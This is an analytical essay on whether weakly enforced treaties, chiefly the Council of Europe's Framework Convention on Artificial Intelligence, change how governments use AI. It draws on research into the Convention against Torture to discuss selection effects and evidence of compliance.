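# Do framework conventions with weak enforcement change how states deploy AI?

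## What framework conventions are and how a treaty might change a government's conduct

A framework convention is a binding treaty in which states accept general duties and leave the detail to national law or later agreements. The best-known example is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. In this 1992 treaty, governments agreed to keep greenhouse gases below a dangerous level but did not settle how much each country had to cut. The Kyoto Protocol set numerical targets five years later. A protocol is a more specific treaty that states later add to a framework convention, and some framework conventions never get one.

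The only framework convention on artificial intelligence is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI convention), which deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty specifically on AI governance. The convention has no court or penalties, and it gives states wide choice over security uses and private companies. People disagree about whether a treaty like this can change what a government does when it scores welfare claims by algorithm or scans a crowd for faces.

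### Signature, ratification and force

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. It first signs the treaty, which expresses formal support for the text but does not yet oblige the state to carry it out. Under the general law of treaties, however, a signatory should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. The state then ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament, and so consents to be legally bound by it. A treaty enters into force only when enough signatories have ratified it, and the states and organisations it then binds are called parties.

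The AI convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and a three-month wait, according to the news site Eunews. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The European Union completed that ratification on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The convention was therefore not yet in force in October and, strictly speaking, had no parties.

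A state can also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state alone. A declaration is milder and explains how the state reads a provision or which of the treaty's options it chooses. The AI convention, for example, lets states either apply its duties to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". Norway declared on signing that it would apply the duties, while Ukraine chose to take other measures.

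Enforcement is weak when a treaty relies only on reporting, discussion and national oversight, with no court, penalty or trade measure behind it. Under a trade treaty, by contrast, if one country raises a tariff it promised not to raise, its partner can raise one in return. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) points out that this kind of retaliation does little to protect human rights, because a government that mistreats its own citizens does not directly harm other states. The same is true of much government AI, since a faulty benefits algorithm in one country does not harm its neighbours.

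### Treaties and declarations

Governments also issue free-standing declarations on AI, which are easily confused with treaties because leaders "sign" both. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the text, parts of which are quite specific. The signatories, which include companies, undertake to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models (the most capable AI systems), publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and share information about serious incidents. Developers promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and to have mechanisms for shutting down their models.

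A declaration, by contrast, has no parties and needs no parliamentary vote or ratification, and a signatory that ignores it breaks no treaty. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Paris Call contains no shared risk limits, that the French safety group CeSIA thought it too weak, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Without ratification, joining is quick. The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states and ten companies and was open to additions. A day later, the Dutch government's list had nine of each. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), whereas the AI convention had received one ratification in two years.

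The United Nations is at an earlier stage still. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would cover common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted states to develop it within a year. The next day he took the request to the Security Council, where he also repeated his call for a "legally binding instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The proposed framework is still only a request, with no text, and could become a treaty or something much looser.

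Whether an agreement is legally binding is separate from how precise it is. The Paris Call is fairly detailed but not legally binding, while a framework convention binds its parties to duties that may be very general. Whether those duties have any effect depends on what happens inside a country after it ratifies.

### How a treaty without penalties could work

A treaty can change a government's conduct most directly by leading to new national law. Before ratifying, a government normally compares the treaty with its own statutes, and it can propose a bill to fill any gap it finds. Officials who already wanted such a bill gain a reason and an opportunity to propose it. Once the statute passes, the treaty's weakness matters much less, because national regulators and courts enforce the statute like any other. The effect of a framework convention depends almost entirely on this step, because national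 law turns a general duty of transparency into a rule about which agency must publish what. However, a government can skip this step by announcing that existing law is good enough.

A treaty can also change a government's conduct through national courts. In some countries a ratified treaty becomes part of domestic law, and a person can rely on it directly before a judge. In others, including the United Kingdom, judges can apply it only after parliament has put it into a statute, though they may use the treaty to interpret an unclear statute. Whoever brings the case must know that an algorithm had a part in the decision about them, find some evidence of how it worked, and come before a judge who is independent enough to rule against the government. The duty must also be definite enough for a judge to apply, and general duties often are not. In *Do international human rights treaties improve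 respect for human rights?*, Neumayer (2005) cautions anyone measuring the effect of courts that access to a fair legal process is itself a human right, so the claim that human rights treaties work best under the rule of law risks being a tautology.

Campaigners and opposition parties can use a ratified treaty without going to court. They can quote the government's own promise back at it, which is harder to dismiss than foreign criticism or a private moral view. Neumayer describes a "spiral model" of how this can happen in a repressive state. At first the opposition is too weak to matter. Then a gross abuse draws the attention of international groups, and the government denies that outsiders have any right to interfere. Under continued pressure it makes tactical concessions, such as releasing a few prisoners or ratifying a treaty. It tends to underestimate the effect of these concessions,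 because once it has accepted the norm in public it can no longer reject it in principle, and each concession strengthens domestic groups. In the last stage, the government follows the rules. None of these steps is inevitable, and the process can stall for years. It also depends on campaigners finding out what the government is doing, which is hard when the software runs inside a ministry.

Self-reporting requires a state to describe periodically what it has done to carry out the treaty. Its defenders point to practical effects, though it looks weak because the state assesses its own work. To write the report, a ministry has to ask its agencies which AI systems they run and under what rules, which it may not have done before. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states mostly intend to keep their treaties and fall short because they lack capacity. On that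 view, which Neumayer calls the managerial model, a report shows where a state needs help, and sanctions are irrelevant.

The meetings at which states discuss their reports may also influence what governments do. Harold Koh, another legal scholar, thought that officials who keep meeting and arguing over what a norm means gradually come to accept it. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks argued that people conform because being the odd one out is uncomfortable, whether or not anyone has persuaded them. Neumayer grants that this might happen where compliance demands little, but thinks it "highly unlikely" for rulers who violate rights in order to stay in power. A benefits office might well change its procedures after a few rounds of awkward questions, but a security service that tracks dissidents is less likely to.

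Finally, a treaty might influence a government through its reputation among other states. A government that openly breaks one promise may find it harder to persuade others to accept its next one, and it may lose standing in a group to which it wants to belong. But other governments have to notice the violation and care about it. Neumayer observes that countries take relatively little interest in violations abroad unless their own citizens are among the victims, and that powerful countries rarely give human rights priority in their foreign policy. A government's reputation also cannot suffer from its use of an AI system that outsiders do not know about. Hathaway contrasts human rights treaties with the International Monetary Fund's rules against certain currency restrictions, where information about compliance is readily available.

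### The sceptic's reply

Sceptics reply that states sign treaties when they can do so without changing their conduct. If monitoring is poor and other states are indifferent, a government with a bad record can ratify as a gesture of good will and carry on as before, while one with a good record can ratify because it already does what the treaty requires.

Neumayer takes a more formal version of this argument from economists who study treaties with game theory. No world police force exists, so a treaty's members have to punish violations themselves. A state that breaks the treaty will take the threat of punishment seriously only if the other members would be better off carrying it out than negotiating a new deal afterwards. Few threats meet that condition, so the treaties that remain possible are either demanding ones among a small number of states or ones with many members that ask for little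 beyond what those members would have done anyway. A framework convention open to all states, with duties general enough for all of them to accept, looks very much like the second kind.

Hathaway argues that by ratifying a treaty, a government also declares its position to the world, and that others may reward it for this without checking its conduct. Ratification is then a "relatively costless step" that can offset pressure for changes that are harder to make. If she is right, a weak treaty can do harm, because critics ease their pressure while the abuse continues or even grows.

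The slow pace of ratification doesn't fit the sceptic's case well. If ratifying placed no burden on states, nearly all of them should do it quickly, but 20 of the 21 signatories of the AI convention had still not ratified after two years. They may expect the duties to constrain them, or ratification may just be a low priority for their parliaments, which would not help the case for the treaty.

The sceptic and the optimist may also be describing different countries, as Neumayer's own statistical results suggest. He found that ratification tended to go with better practice the more democratic a country was, or the more its citizens took part in international non-governmental organisations. In very autocratic countries with weak civil society, he found no effect, and sometimes more violations.

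### Compliance, effectiveness and the selection effect

A government complies with a treaty if it behaves as the treaty requires, but the treaty is effective only if it changes how the government behaves. A government that has never used facial recognition fully complies with a duty to supervise it, even though the treaty has had no effect. A treaty can also have a large effect without bringing a government into compliance. For example, a government that halves its wrongful decisions under pressure from a treaty may still be in breach.

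The European Union shows how a party can comply with a treaty that has not changed its conduct. When it ratified the AI convention, it declared that it would apply the duties to private actors through its AI Act, a regulation adopted in June 2024, three months before the convention opened for signature. The EU can therefore meet its duties regarding companies largely by enforcing a law it had already passed. Eunews reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, greeted the signing with the words "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", which implies that the Act influenced the treaty. The convention could still change the EU's conduct later, for instance by making a future legislature slower to weaken the Act, but confirming that would require knowing what the legislature would have done without the convention.

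That missing comparison is the central difficulty in measuring any treaty. The obvious substitute is to compare states that ratified with states that did not, and it can mislead badly. Imagine 100 states. Forty have good practice, with an abuse rate of 10%, and sixty have poor practice, with a rate of 50%. Ratifying is easier for states that already behave well, so 30 of the good ones ratify and only 20 of the poor ones. The average among the 50 ratifiers is

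(30 × 10% + 20 × 50%) / 50 = 26%.

Of the 50 states that stay out, 10 are good and 40 are poor, and their average abuse rate is 42%. The average is 16 percentage points lower among ratifiers, even though the treaty changed no state's rate. Crediting the treaty with a difference that exists because certain kinds of states choose to join is an error called the selection effect.

The error can also run in the opposite direction. Suppose abusive states join to shield themselves from criticism, as Hathaway's argument suggests they might, so that 40 poor states ratify and only 10 good ones do. The ratifiers then average 42% and the outsiders 26%, so a treaty with no effect appears to make governments worse. The comparison can also hide a real benefit. If ratification cut abuse in each of the 40 poor states from 50% to 40%, the ratifiers' average would fall to 34%. That is still 8 points above the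 outsiders' average, so the treaty would look harmful even though it improved conduct in 40 states.

In principle, researchers can remove the false effect by comparing ratifiers with similar states that did not ratify. In the first two cases, good ratifiers and good outsiders are both at 10%, so the effect disappears. Researchers can't directly observe which real states are good, so they use stand-ins such as wealth, war and the level of democracy. Hathaway did this for 166 countries over nearly forty years. Ratifiers generally had better human rights ratings in the raw figures, but after she allowed for other influences, ratification was quite often associated with worse ratings than expected. She did not conclude that treaties must cause abuse. States with worse practices may be more inclined to ratify, and outside observers may learn more about violations in countries that have joined.

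Comparing a country before and after it ratifies a treaty avoids some of these problems, but a new government may ratify the treaty and reform the police in the same year for the same reasons. The AI convention's effect will be no easier to judge. Norway, Switzerland, Canada and Japan have signed it, while China and Russia have not. If the signatories use AI with more restraint than other countries in 2030, much of that difference may have existed before they signed.

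## The Council of Europe convention on AI: duties, exemptions and status

The AI convention has 36 articles, and its duties apply to an AI system from design to retirement. The Council of Europe (2024) published the text with an explanatory report, which comments on each article. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but governments negotiated it alongside the treaty, and it is the best guide to the vaguer phrases.

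According to the commentary, the convention requires parties to apply their existing human rights obligations to AI and creates no new human rights. Under most of its duties, each party shall "adopt or maintain" certain measures, and the word "maintain" lets a government rely on laws it already has. It may also rely on guidance, circulars and other measures without legal force. The government should examine the risks before deciding whether its existing rules are enough, but nobody outside the country has to approve its decision. It can therefore ratify the convention and comply with its text without passing a new law.

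The convention takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD. It covers machines that infer from their input how to produce a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The drafters wanted to distinguish these from simpler software that only carries out rules people wrote. Software that adds ten points to a benefits claimant's score for every late form, under a rule an official wrote, may therefore fall outside the convention, however harsh the result.

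### Public bodies, contractors and companies

Article 3 sets out which AI systems the duties cover. Under Article 3(1)(a), each party must apply the convention to public authorities, such as ministries, regions, cities and independent agencies, and to private actors acting on their behalf. The explanatory report counts a company as acting for an authority when it works under a public contract or provides a public service. The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, connects this to the general rule of international law that a state is responsible for the conduct of those to whom it delegates public powers and those who act under its direction. She expects some argument over what acting on an authority's behalf means, since the line between public and private functions is not settled. Even so, the clause is one of the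 firmest in the treaty because it does not contain the qualifier "where appropriate".

The clause on other private actors, Article 3(1)(b), is much looser. A party must "address risks and impacts" from their use of AI, either by applying Chapters II to VI of the convention, which contain the main duties, or by taking other measures. The party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies the convention, and can amend the declaration at any time. It must do something, but according to the explanatory report, voluntary measures can be enough and legislation is not required. The drafters expected parties that chose the second option to develop their approach over time. Stoyanova finds it hard to tell the two options apart, because both leave a government free to choose its means.

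Only three of the 21 signatories had made a private-sector declaration by 23 October 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces all three. Norway committed in a single sentence to apply the convention's duties to private actors, while Ukraine promised other measures but named none. (In a separate declaration, Ukraine excluded its Russian-occupied territory until it regains control there.) The European Union also chose to apply the duties, but it relies on its AI Act, and possibly other EU law, to do so. If the EU later narrowed the Act, it would still be bound by its promise under the convention but would have less law with which to keep it. The other 18 signatories must declare their choice by the time they ratify.

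### National security, defence and research

The national-security exemption in Article 3(2) is optional. A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, whether a state agency or a company carries them out. "Related to" is broad enough to cover activities that are not necessary for national security. The convention does not define national security or name anyone to decide whether a government has interpreted the term too broadly. A party must declare its choice on private actors, but it does not have to declare that it is using the exemption. The periodic reports cover only what a party has done under Article 3(1), so a government could exempt a system without telling the other parties that the system exists.

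Parties accept the exemption "with the understanding that" the activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. The explanatory report sets out the usual tests, under which an interference with human rights must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. These tests come from other treaties, which bind their members anyway. For Council of Europe members, those treaties include the European Convention on Human Rights, which has a court. Canada, Japan and the United States are not parties to that convention, so this condition gives people there no access to its court.

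The national security exemption applies only to the extent that an activity actually concerns national security, so the treaty still covers a system's use for other purposes. It also covers ordinary police work, even against threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake. These limits are more useful for burglary and fraud than for terrorism or organised crime, where a government can plausibly describe the same investigation as either police work or national security.

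Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence from the convention. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. A party could choose to apply the convention to its intelligence service, but it cannot bring defence within it. The defence exclusion also lacks the condition about human rights, although according to the explanatory report, other international law still covers military AI. The EU's AI Act also excludes military and national-security uses.

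Article 3(3) exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. The convention would probably not cover a university that trains a face-matching program on photographs of consenting volunteers, but it would cover a police force that tries the program on passers-by. Once a system is in use, the convention also covers how its makers designed it.

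### Remedies, notice and risk assessment

For systems the treaty covers, the strength of a duty depends on small differences in wording. Parties must take measures "to ensure" transparency, oversight, accountability and the protection of personal data. They need only take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions. A government that tries and fails to prevent this may still have met its duty, though it would have broken a duty to ensure it. Article 12 asks for measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability, and Article 13 only calls on governments to allow supervised test environments.

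Article 14, on remedies, combines firm and soft wording. A party must provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, but only to the extent that its other international obligations already require them. It must ensure that information about any system with the potential to "significantly affect human rights" is documented and given to authorised bodies. The people affected receive this information only "where appropriate and applicable", and it must be enough for them to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". The party must also give them an effective way to complain to a competent authority, a duty that has no such qualifier.

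The duties in Article 14 depend on the words "significantly" and "substantially", and the explanatory report leaves each party to decide what they mean. Stoyanova objects that this creates two classes of human rights harm. Human rights law normally requires a remedy for small interferences as well as large ones, though the procedure for small ones can be simpler. A government could decide that a system's effects are not significant and so avoid keeping the records that would let anyone challenge that decision.

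Article 15 requires effective procedural guarantees where an AI system significantly affects human rights. The explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example, but the treaty text does not mention it. Under the article's second paragraph, parties must "seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context", that people know when they are interacting with a machine. This would normally cover a chatbot on a government website, but not obviously someone whose file an algorithm scores in the background, because that person never interacts with the system.

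Article 16, on risk management, is firmer and more detailed. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include monitoring and documentation and apply repeatedly over a system's life. Testing before first use and consulting the people affected are required only "where appropriate". The measures can vary with the severity and likelihood of harm, so a party need not examine a spelling checker as closely as a system for asylum claims.

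The same article requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention bans no use of AI outright, and each party decides which uses are incompatible and whether to ban them. A government could fully meet this requirement by examining live facial recognition and concluding that it is acceptable with safeguards, though Article 4 would still oblige it to keep the practice within human rights law.

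The committee that drafted the convention later developed a method for these assessments, as Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* notes. It adopted the method, called HUDERIA (human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment), in November 2024. An assessor first gathers information about the system's purpose, design and setting to decide whether it needs closer review. The assessor then consults people whom the system may affect and rates the possible harms by scale, scope, likelihood and reversibility. For example, a city can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped more easily than it can reverse any resulting eviction. Finally, the assessor plans how to reduce the harms and provide remedies, and reassesses the system as it changes.

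The HUDERIA assessment method is voluntary, so parties can adapt it or use another. The first draft of the convention would have required parties to base their method on a model in an appendix to the treaty. HUDERIA may still be useful as guidance for a ministry that has never assessed an algorithm.

### Five systems under Article 3

Suppose a city uses a machine-learning model to score welfare claims for likely fraud, and an official sees a high score and stops a family's payments. The city is a public authority, so under Article 3(1)(a) the convention's duties on transparency, discrimination, privacy, remedies, risk management and oversight apply. Losing an income would probably count as a significant effect, so someone should have documented the model. If the official relied substantially on the score, the family should be able to get enough information to contest the decision. The notice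 rule for chatbots does not help them. They are unlikely to ask about a score they don't know exists, and whether anyone has to tell them about it unasked depends on the phrase "where appropriate and applicable".

If the city pays a company to run the same model, the same duties apply, because the company is acting on the city's behalf. The country's private-sector declaration does not change this, but it would matter if the company also sold the model to a bank for screening loan applicants, since the bank acts for itself and falls under Article 3(1)(b).

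An intelligence agency may use a similar model to rate air travellers as possible security threats. Under Article 3(2), the country can decline to apply any of the convention's duties to that use. A traveller whom the agency wrongly flags would have to rely on national law or another human rights treaty. If customs officers began using the same ratings to look for smuggled cigarettes, the convention's full set of public-sector duties would apply to that new use, but an outsider would find it hard to learn that it had begun.

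An army's tool for selecting targets is the simplest case. The convention excludes national defence, so none of its duties apply to the tool, whatever the laws of war require.

A company's tool for ranking job applicants falls under Article 3(1)(b), and applicants' protection could differ considerably even among countries bound by the treaty. In Norway, the duties in Chapters II to VI would apply. Ukraine would have to address the tool's risks but could choose how, perhaps with a voluntary code. In the EU, protection would come mainly from the AI Act. The United Kingdom signed without a declaration, so a British applicant cannot yet know which option would apply.

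### Meetings, reports and oversight

The Conference of the Parties consists of representatives of the governments that the treaty binds. It has no fixed calendar, and the Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes it when necessary. The Secretary General must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body, requests it. The Conference can recommend how parties should interpret and apply the convention. Its recommendations are not binding, though the explanatory report states that parties are expected to take them into account in good faith.

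Under Article 24 of the convention, each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and "periodically thereafter". The Conference sets the format and procedure, and presumably the later intervals. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty taking effect, so a party that keeps objecting can hold out for weak rules. The convention provides no committee of independent experts to check the reports and no international body to hear individuals' complaints. It does allow public hearings and cooperation with outside groups, which a determined Conference could use to question governments quite closely.

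National oversight may matter more. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one effective mechanism for overseeing compliance. The mechanism must be independent and impartial, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs, and the article does not soften these requirements with "as appropriate". But the explanatory report lets a government place the oversight body inside an existing department if the body keeps enough distance from those it supervises. Stoyanova points out that the report's call for distance covers the executive and the legislature but does not mention companies. She also notes that the treaty does not connect oversight with remedies, so the body that oversees the city's fraud score need not have the power to hear the family's complaint.

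Under Article 29, parties that disagree about the convention must negotiate or use another peaceful method of their choice, which can include the Conference. No court has compulsory jurisdiction over such a dispute.

Article 34 forbids every reservation but one, which lets a federal state limit its obligations to fit the division of powers between its central government and its regions. The convention must still apply to the central government, which has to encourage the regions to act. In a country that made this reservation, the convention would cover a federal benefits agency but might not cover a city's fraud-scoring system. Other states have little need for reservations because the convention already lets them leave out national security and choose how to deal with companies.

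Any party can withdraw at any time. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends, so a government that gave notice on 10 January would no longer be bound by the convention from 1 May.

### How the drafts changed

The drafting committee's chair proposed a considerably stronger treaty in June 2022. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022) applied to AI whether public or private actors used it. It gave people a right to know when an AI system made or substantially informed a decision affecting their rights, and a right to human review. It banned public authorities from using biometrics to identify people or infer their emotions, and banned some kinds of social scoring. Before using AI, a public body needed a legal basis and had to consider whether the use was necessary and proportionate. The draft excluded national defence but not national security,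 which appeared only as a ground for necessary and proportionate limits on the procedural rights.

Most of this was removed within about a year. The revised draft of early 2023 dropped the bans and the graded risk levels, according to Stoyanova, who compared the published versions. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) removed the direct coverage of private actors and the right to human review. It kept a right to know when one is dealing with a machine, but the final text reduced this to a duty to "seek to ensure" notice. National supervisory authorities, which could have banned systems under the first draft, became "oversight mechanisms" without that power.

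A few provisions became stronger. The December 2023 draft added labelling of AI-generated content to the transparency duty. The July draft only called on parties to adopt measures against inequality, but in the final text they undertake to adopt or maintain them.

The Zero Draft was the chair's opening proposal, and no government had agreed to it. Its rights were also less absolute than they sound, because national law would have governed how people exercised them. The later changes therefore show how far the convention fell short of the chair's proposal, but they do not prove that states withdrew protections they had once accepted.

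It is also unclear who asked for the changes. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the United States had civil society organisations excluded from the drafting. According to the explanatory report, 68 representatives of civil society and industry were observers in the negotiations. Both accounts can be true if the observers attended the plenary sessions while states drafted the text in closed meetings. In 2025, Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat for the governments' positions, and the secretariat replied that they were not public. She concludes that the influence of any single state is difficult to document.

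### Are general duties weaker?

The case for a framework convention goes back to a feasibility study that an earlier Council of Europe committee completed in December 2020. According to Stoyanova, the study gave three reasons: detailed obligations might be premature for a technology that was still changing, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and more states would be willing to join a general treaty. Results on membership have been mixed so far. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have signed, and some of them might have refused a stricter text, but none of the five has ratified the convention.

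Critics objected to the exemptions more than to the general wording. ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024), whose signatories included Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, asked negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. In April 2024, the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly took a similar view of companies. Its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights* (2024) called the different treatment of private actors "a significant loophole", because companies develop and use so many AI systems, and urged all member states to close it by declaring that the duties applied in full.

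The Assembly accepted that a treaty for many legal systems had to be flexible, but it proposed specific changes. One would have deleted the separate defence exclusion and allowed a party to limit the convention only where an activity was "necessary" to protect national security or defence. Others would have added human review to Article 15, required mechanisms for banning or limiting unacceptable uses, and given oversight bodies the power to investigate and act on complaints. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention a month later without any of these changes.

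Stoyanova agrees that the drafting lowered the level of protection, but she denies that abstract duties must be weaker than detailed ones. She mainly compares the convention with the EU's AI Act, which imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The Act lists sensitive areas such as asylum, but exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they only perform a preparatory task. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. An authority could argue that software which sorts asylum files for an officer is merely preparatory, even if the order and selection of the files affect the officer's decision. The convention's general duties have no such list or exemption, and apply once a system has the potential to interfere with human rights.

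She also expects the principles to influence how courts read older human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other Council of Europe treaties when interpreting the European Convention on Human Rights. For example, a judge might use the principle of human dignity to find that a person in a particular situation has a right not to have a machine decide their case.

Her argument is convincing about the reach of the general duties, but less so about remedies. By her own account, the thresholds in Articles 14 and 15 bring back the disputes over significance that trouble her in the AI Act. The convention's advantage over the Act is smaller still in the EU's private sector, because the EU has declared that it will implement the convention through the Act. There can also be nobody in a position to enforce a broad duty, however strongly it is worded. The convention could influence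 judges in Europe, but this would help people in Canada or Japan much less, because their governments are not subject to the European Court.

Supporters see the treaty as a foundation. Rotenberg (2025), who took part in the drafting, credits it in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* with recognising the need to prohibit certain AI systems. This is a generous reading, since the treaty requires parties only to assess whether to ban them. Rotenberg also quotes the US State Department's description of the convention as "a baseline in international law" for governments' use of AI. A baseline can be useful if later protocols build on it, but the convention does not oblige anyone to negotiate them.

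### Signatures and ratifications

The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the ten signatories on the first day, 5 September 2024, at a ceremony in Vilnius. By 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, fifteen of them Council of Europe members. The most recent signatory was Albania, in June 2026. The list does not name individual EU countries because the EU signed for the bloc. Some counts are much higher because they include those countries. Rotenberg's figure of 37 signatories in January 2025, when the list had 11 entries, includes all 27 EU states.

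The EU's ratification was still the only one on that date, and it does not count towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, since the EU is not a member. At least four more ratifications were therefore needed, three of them from members. Some websites wrongly describe the convention as already in force. It cannot enter into force before 1 February 2027, even if the missing ratifications arrived in the last week of October, because of the three-month wait. The first national reports might then not appear until early 2029.

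## The Convention against Torture: a hidden practice of security services

The United Nations Convention against Torture, adopted in 1984 and in force since 1987, is one of the most closely studied human rights treaties. On paper it is stricter than the AI convention. It defines torture as severe physical or mental pain that an official intentionally inflicts, or knowingly allows, for a purpose such as extracting a confession. States must make torture a crime and cannot use war or another emergency to justify it. Unlike the AI convention, the treaty has no national-security exemption. But enforcement is weak, because governments report on themselves to a committee of independent experts and are free to ignore its recommendations.

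Torture is hidden, like the government uses of AI that are hardest to supervise. Police and security services usually torture people in places they control, and they deny it afterwards. To judge whether the treaty works, researchers must first estimate how much torture there is, and they disagree about that almost as much as about the treaty's effect.

### Scoring torture from country reports

No government publishes a count of the people it tortures, so Hathaway built a score from the US State Department's annual reports on human rights abroad. For each country and year from 1985 to 1998, an assistant read the passages on torture and gave a rating from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the report mentioned no abuse, or only isolated beatings by officers whose superiors had disciplined them. A 2 meant occasional rough treatment, and a 3 meant "some" or "occasional" torture. A 4 meant that the report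 described torture with words such as "common", and a 5 that it used "widespread" or "routine". A second reader recoded a fifth of the sample, and agreement between the two, corrected for chance, was 80%.

The raw scores hardly differed, averaging 2.70 for ratifiers and 2.76 for other states across 2,228 observations, each covering one country in one year. Ratifiers of the regional treaties against torture scored worse than non-ratifiers. In the Americas, for instance, states that had ratified the regional convention averaged 3.26, and those that had not averaged 2.96.

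According to *The Cost of Commitment* (2003), a later article by Hathaway, about 40% of the countries with the most recorded torture had ratified the UN convention, roughly the same share as among countries with no recorded torture. States were much more selective about accepting Article 21 of the convention, an optional clause that lets other parties complain about them. The table gives Hathaway's figures for countries that scored at least 6 on a ten-point scale of democracy.

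| Torture score | Had ratified the convention | Had accepted Article 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (little or no torture) | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 (widespread torture) | 51% | 2% |

Governments evidently distinguished between making a promise and letting other states invoke it. An outsider could have learned little about torture in these countries from whether they had ratified the convention, but a good deal from whether they had accepted Article 21, its optional procedure for complaints between states. The AI convention has no optional complaints procedure, so outsiders will not be able to distinguish its future parties in this way.

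Hathaway then tested whether ratifiers scored better or worse than their other characteristics predicted. Her model controlled for war, population, wealth, trade, foreign aid, democracy, changes of regime and a general trend over time. It also included each country's score from the previous year, because torture changes slowly. Officials get used to brutal methods, and many of them keep their jobs when the government changes. She measured the treaty's influence by years since ratification because she expected any effect to build gradually.

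The result depended on how she made the comparison. When she gave each country its own baseline, and so mainly compared each country with itself over time, she found no significant link between ratification and torture. Without these baselines, ratifiers scored significantly worse than expected. For the sample as a whole, then, the apparent harm came from comparing different countries with one another, where the selection effect is the biggest problem.

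Full democracies were the hopeful exception in much of Hathaway's study, but not for torture. Those that ratified the convention scored significantly worse than expected, though the association disappeared when she included less complete democracies. This result is hard to interpret. No full democracy in her data scored above 3, so a worse score usually meant a 2 instead of a 1, and under her rules a single report of an unpunished beating was enough for a 2. A country with a free press and busy defence lawyers will generate more such reports than one without them.

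The legal scholars Goodman and Jinks made a similar objection in 2003. Country reports contain only the abuse that outsiders discover, and a government that ratifies a treaty may also be opening up in other ways, such as by letting visitors into its prisons. Recorded torture can then rise while actual torture falls. They also objected to treating ratification as the moment a treaty begins to work. A state may retrain its police while it is preparing to ratify, or pass the necessary law ten years later. A comparison based on the date of ratification would put the retraining in the wrong period and could easily miss the law.

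Hathaway had considered a reporting effect in her original article and thought it unlikely. She noticed that the State Department seemed to treat countries more leniently just after they ratified, which would make the treaty look better than it was. She also argued that if ratification simply drew more scrutiny, it should have been associated with worse scores under nearly every treaty, but the association was strongest for torture, genocide and the regional agreements. These points are a fair answer to the suggestion that monitors single out ratifiers, but a weaker one to Goodman and Jinks, whose concern was that countries become easier to observe as they reform.

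### Empty promises and the worst abusers

In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) proposed an explanation for how ratification might make abuse worse. Much like Hathaway, they suggested that repressive governments use ratification as a shield against outside pressure. But they also argued that the same empty promise helps campaigners, and that links to international civil society tend to improve a government's conduct. They called this the "paradox of empty promises" and found support for both effects in data on political murder, torture, disappearance and imprisonment from 1976 to 1999.

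Guatemala is one of their examples. It ratified its first global human rights treaty in 1982 and had joined all six of the main ones, including the Convention against Torture, by 1992. Its abuses became extreme in 1994 and 1995. The sequence fits the theory, but Guatemala was also in the middle of a long civil war, which is enough to explain a great deal of violence on its own. Iraq, another of their examples, had ratified all of the six except the Convention against Torture by 1994, while repression was becoming extreme. But they also cite research crediting the convention with changing how Israel interrogated suspected terrorists, so a treaty may be able to change how a security service behaves.

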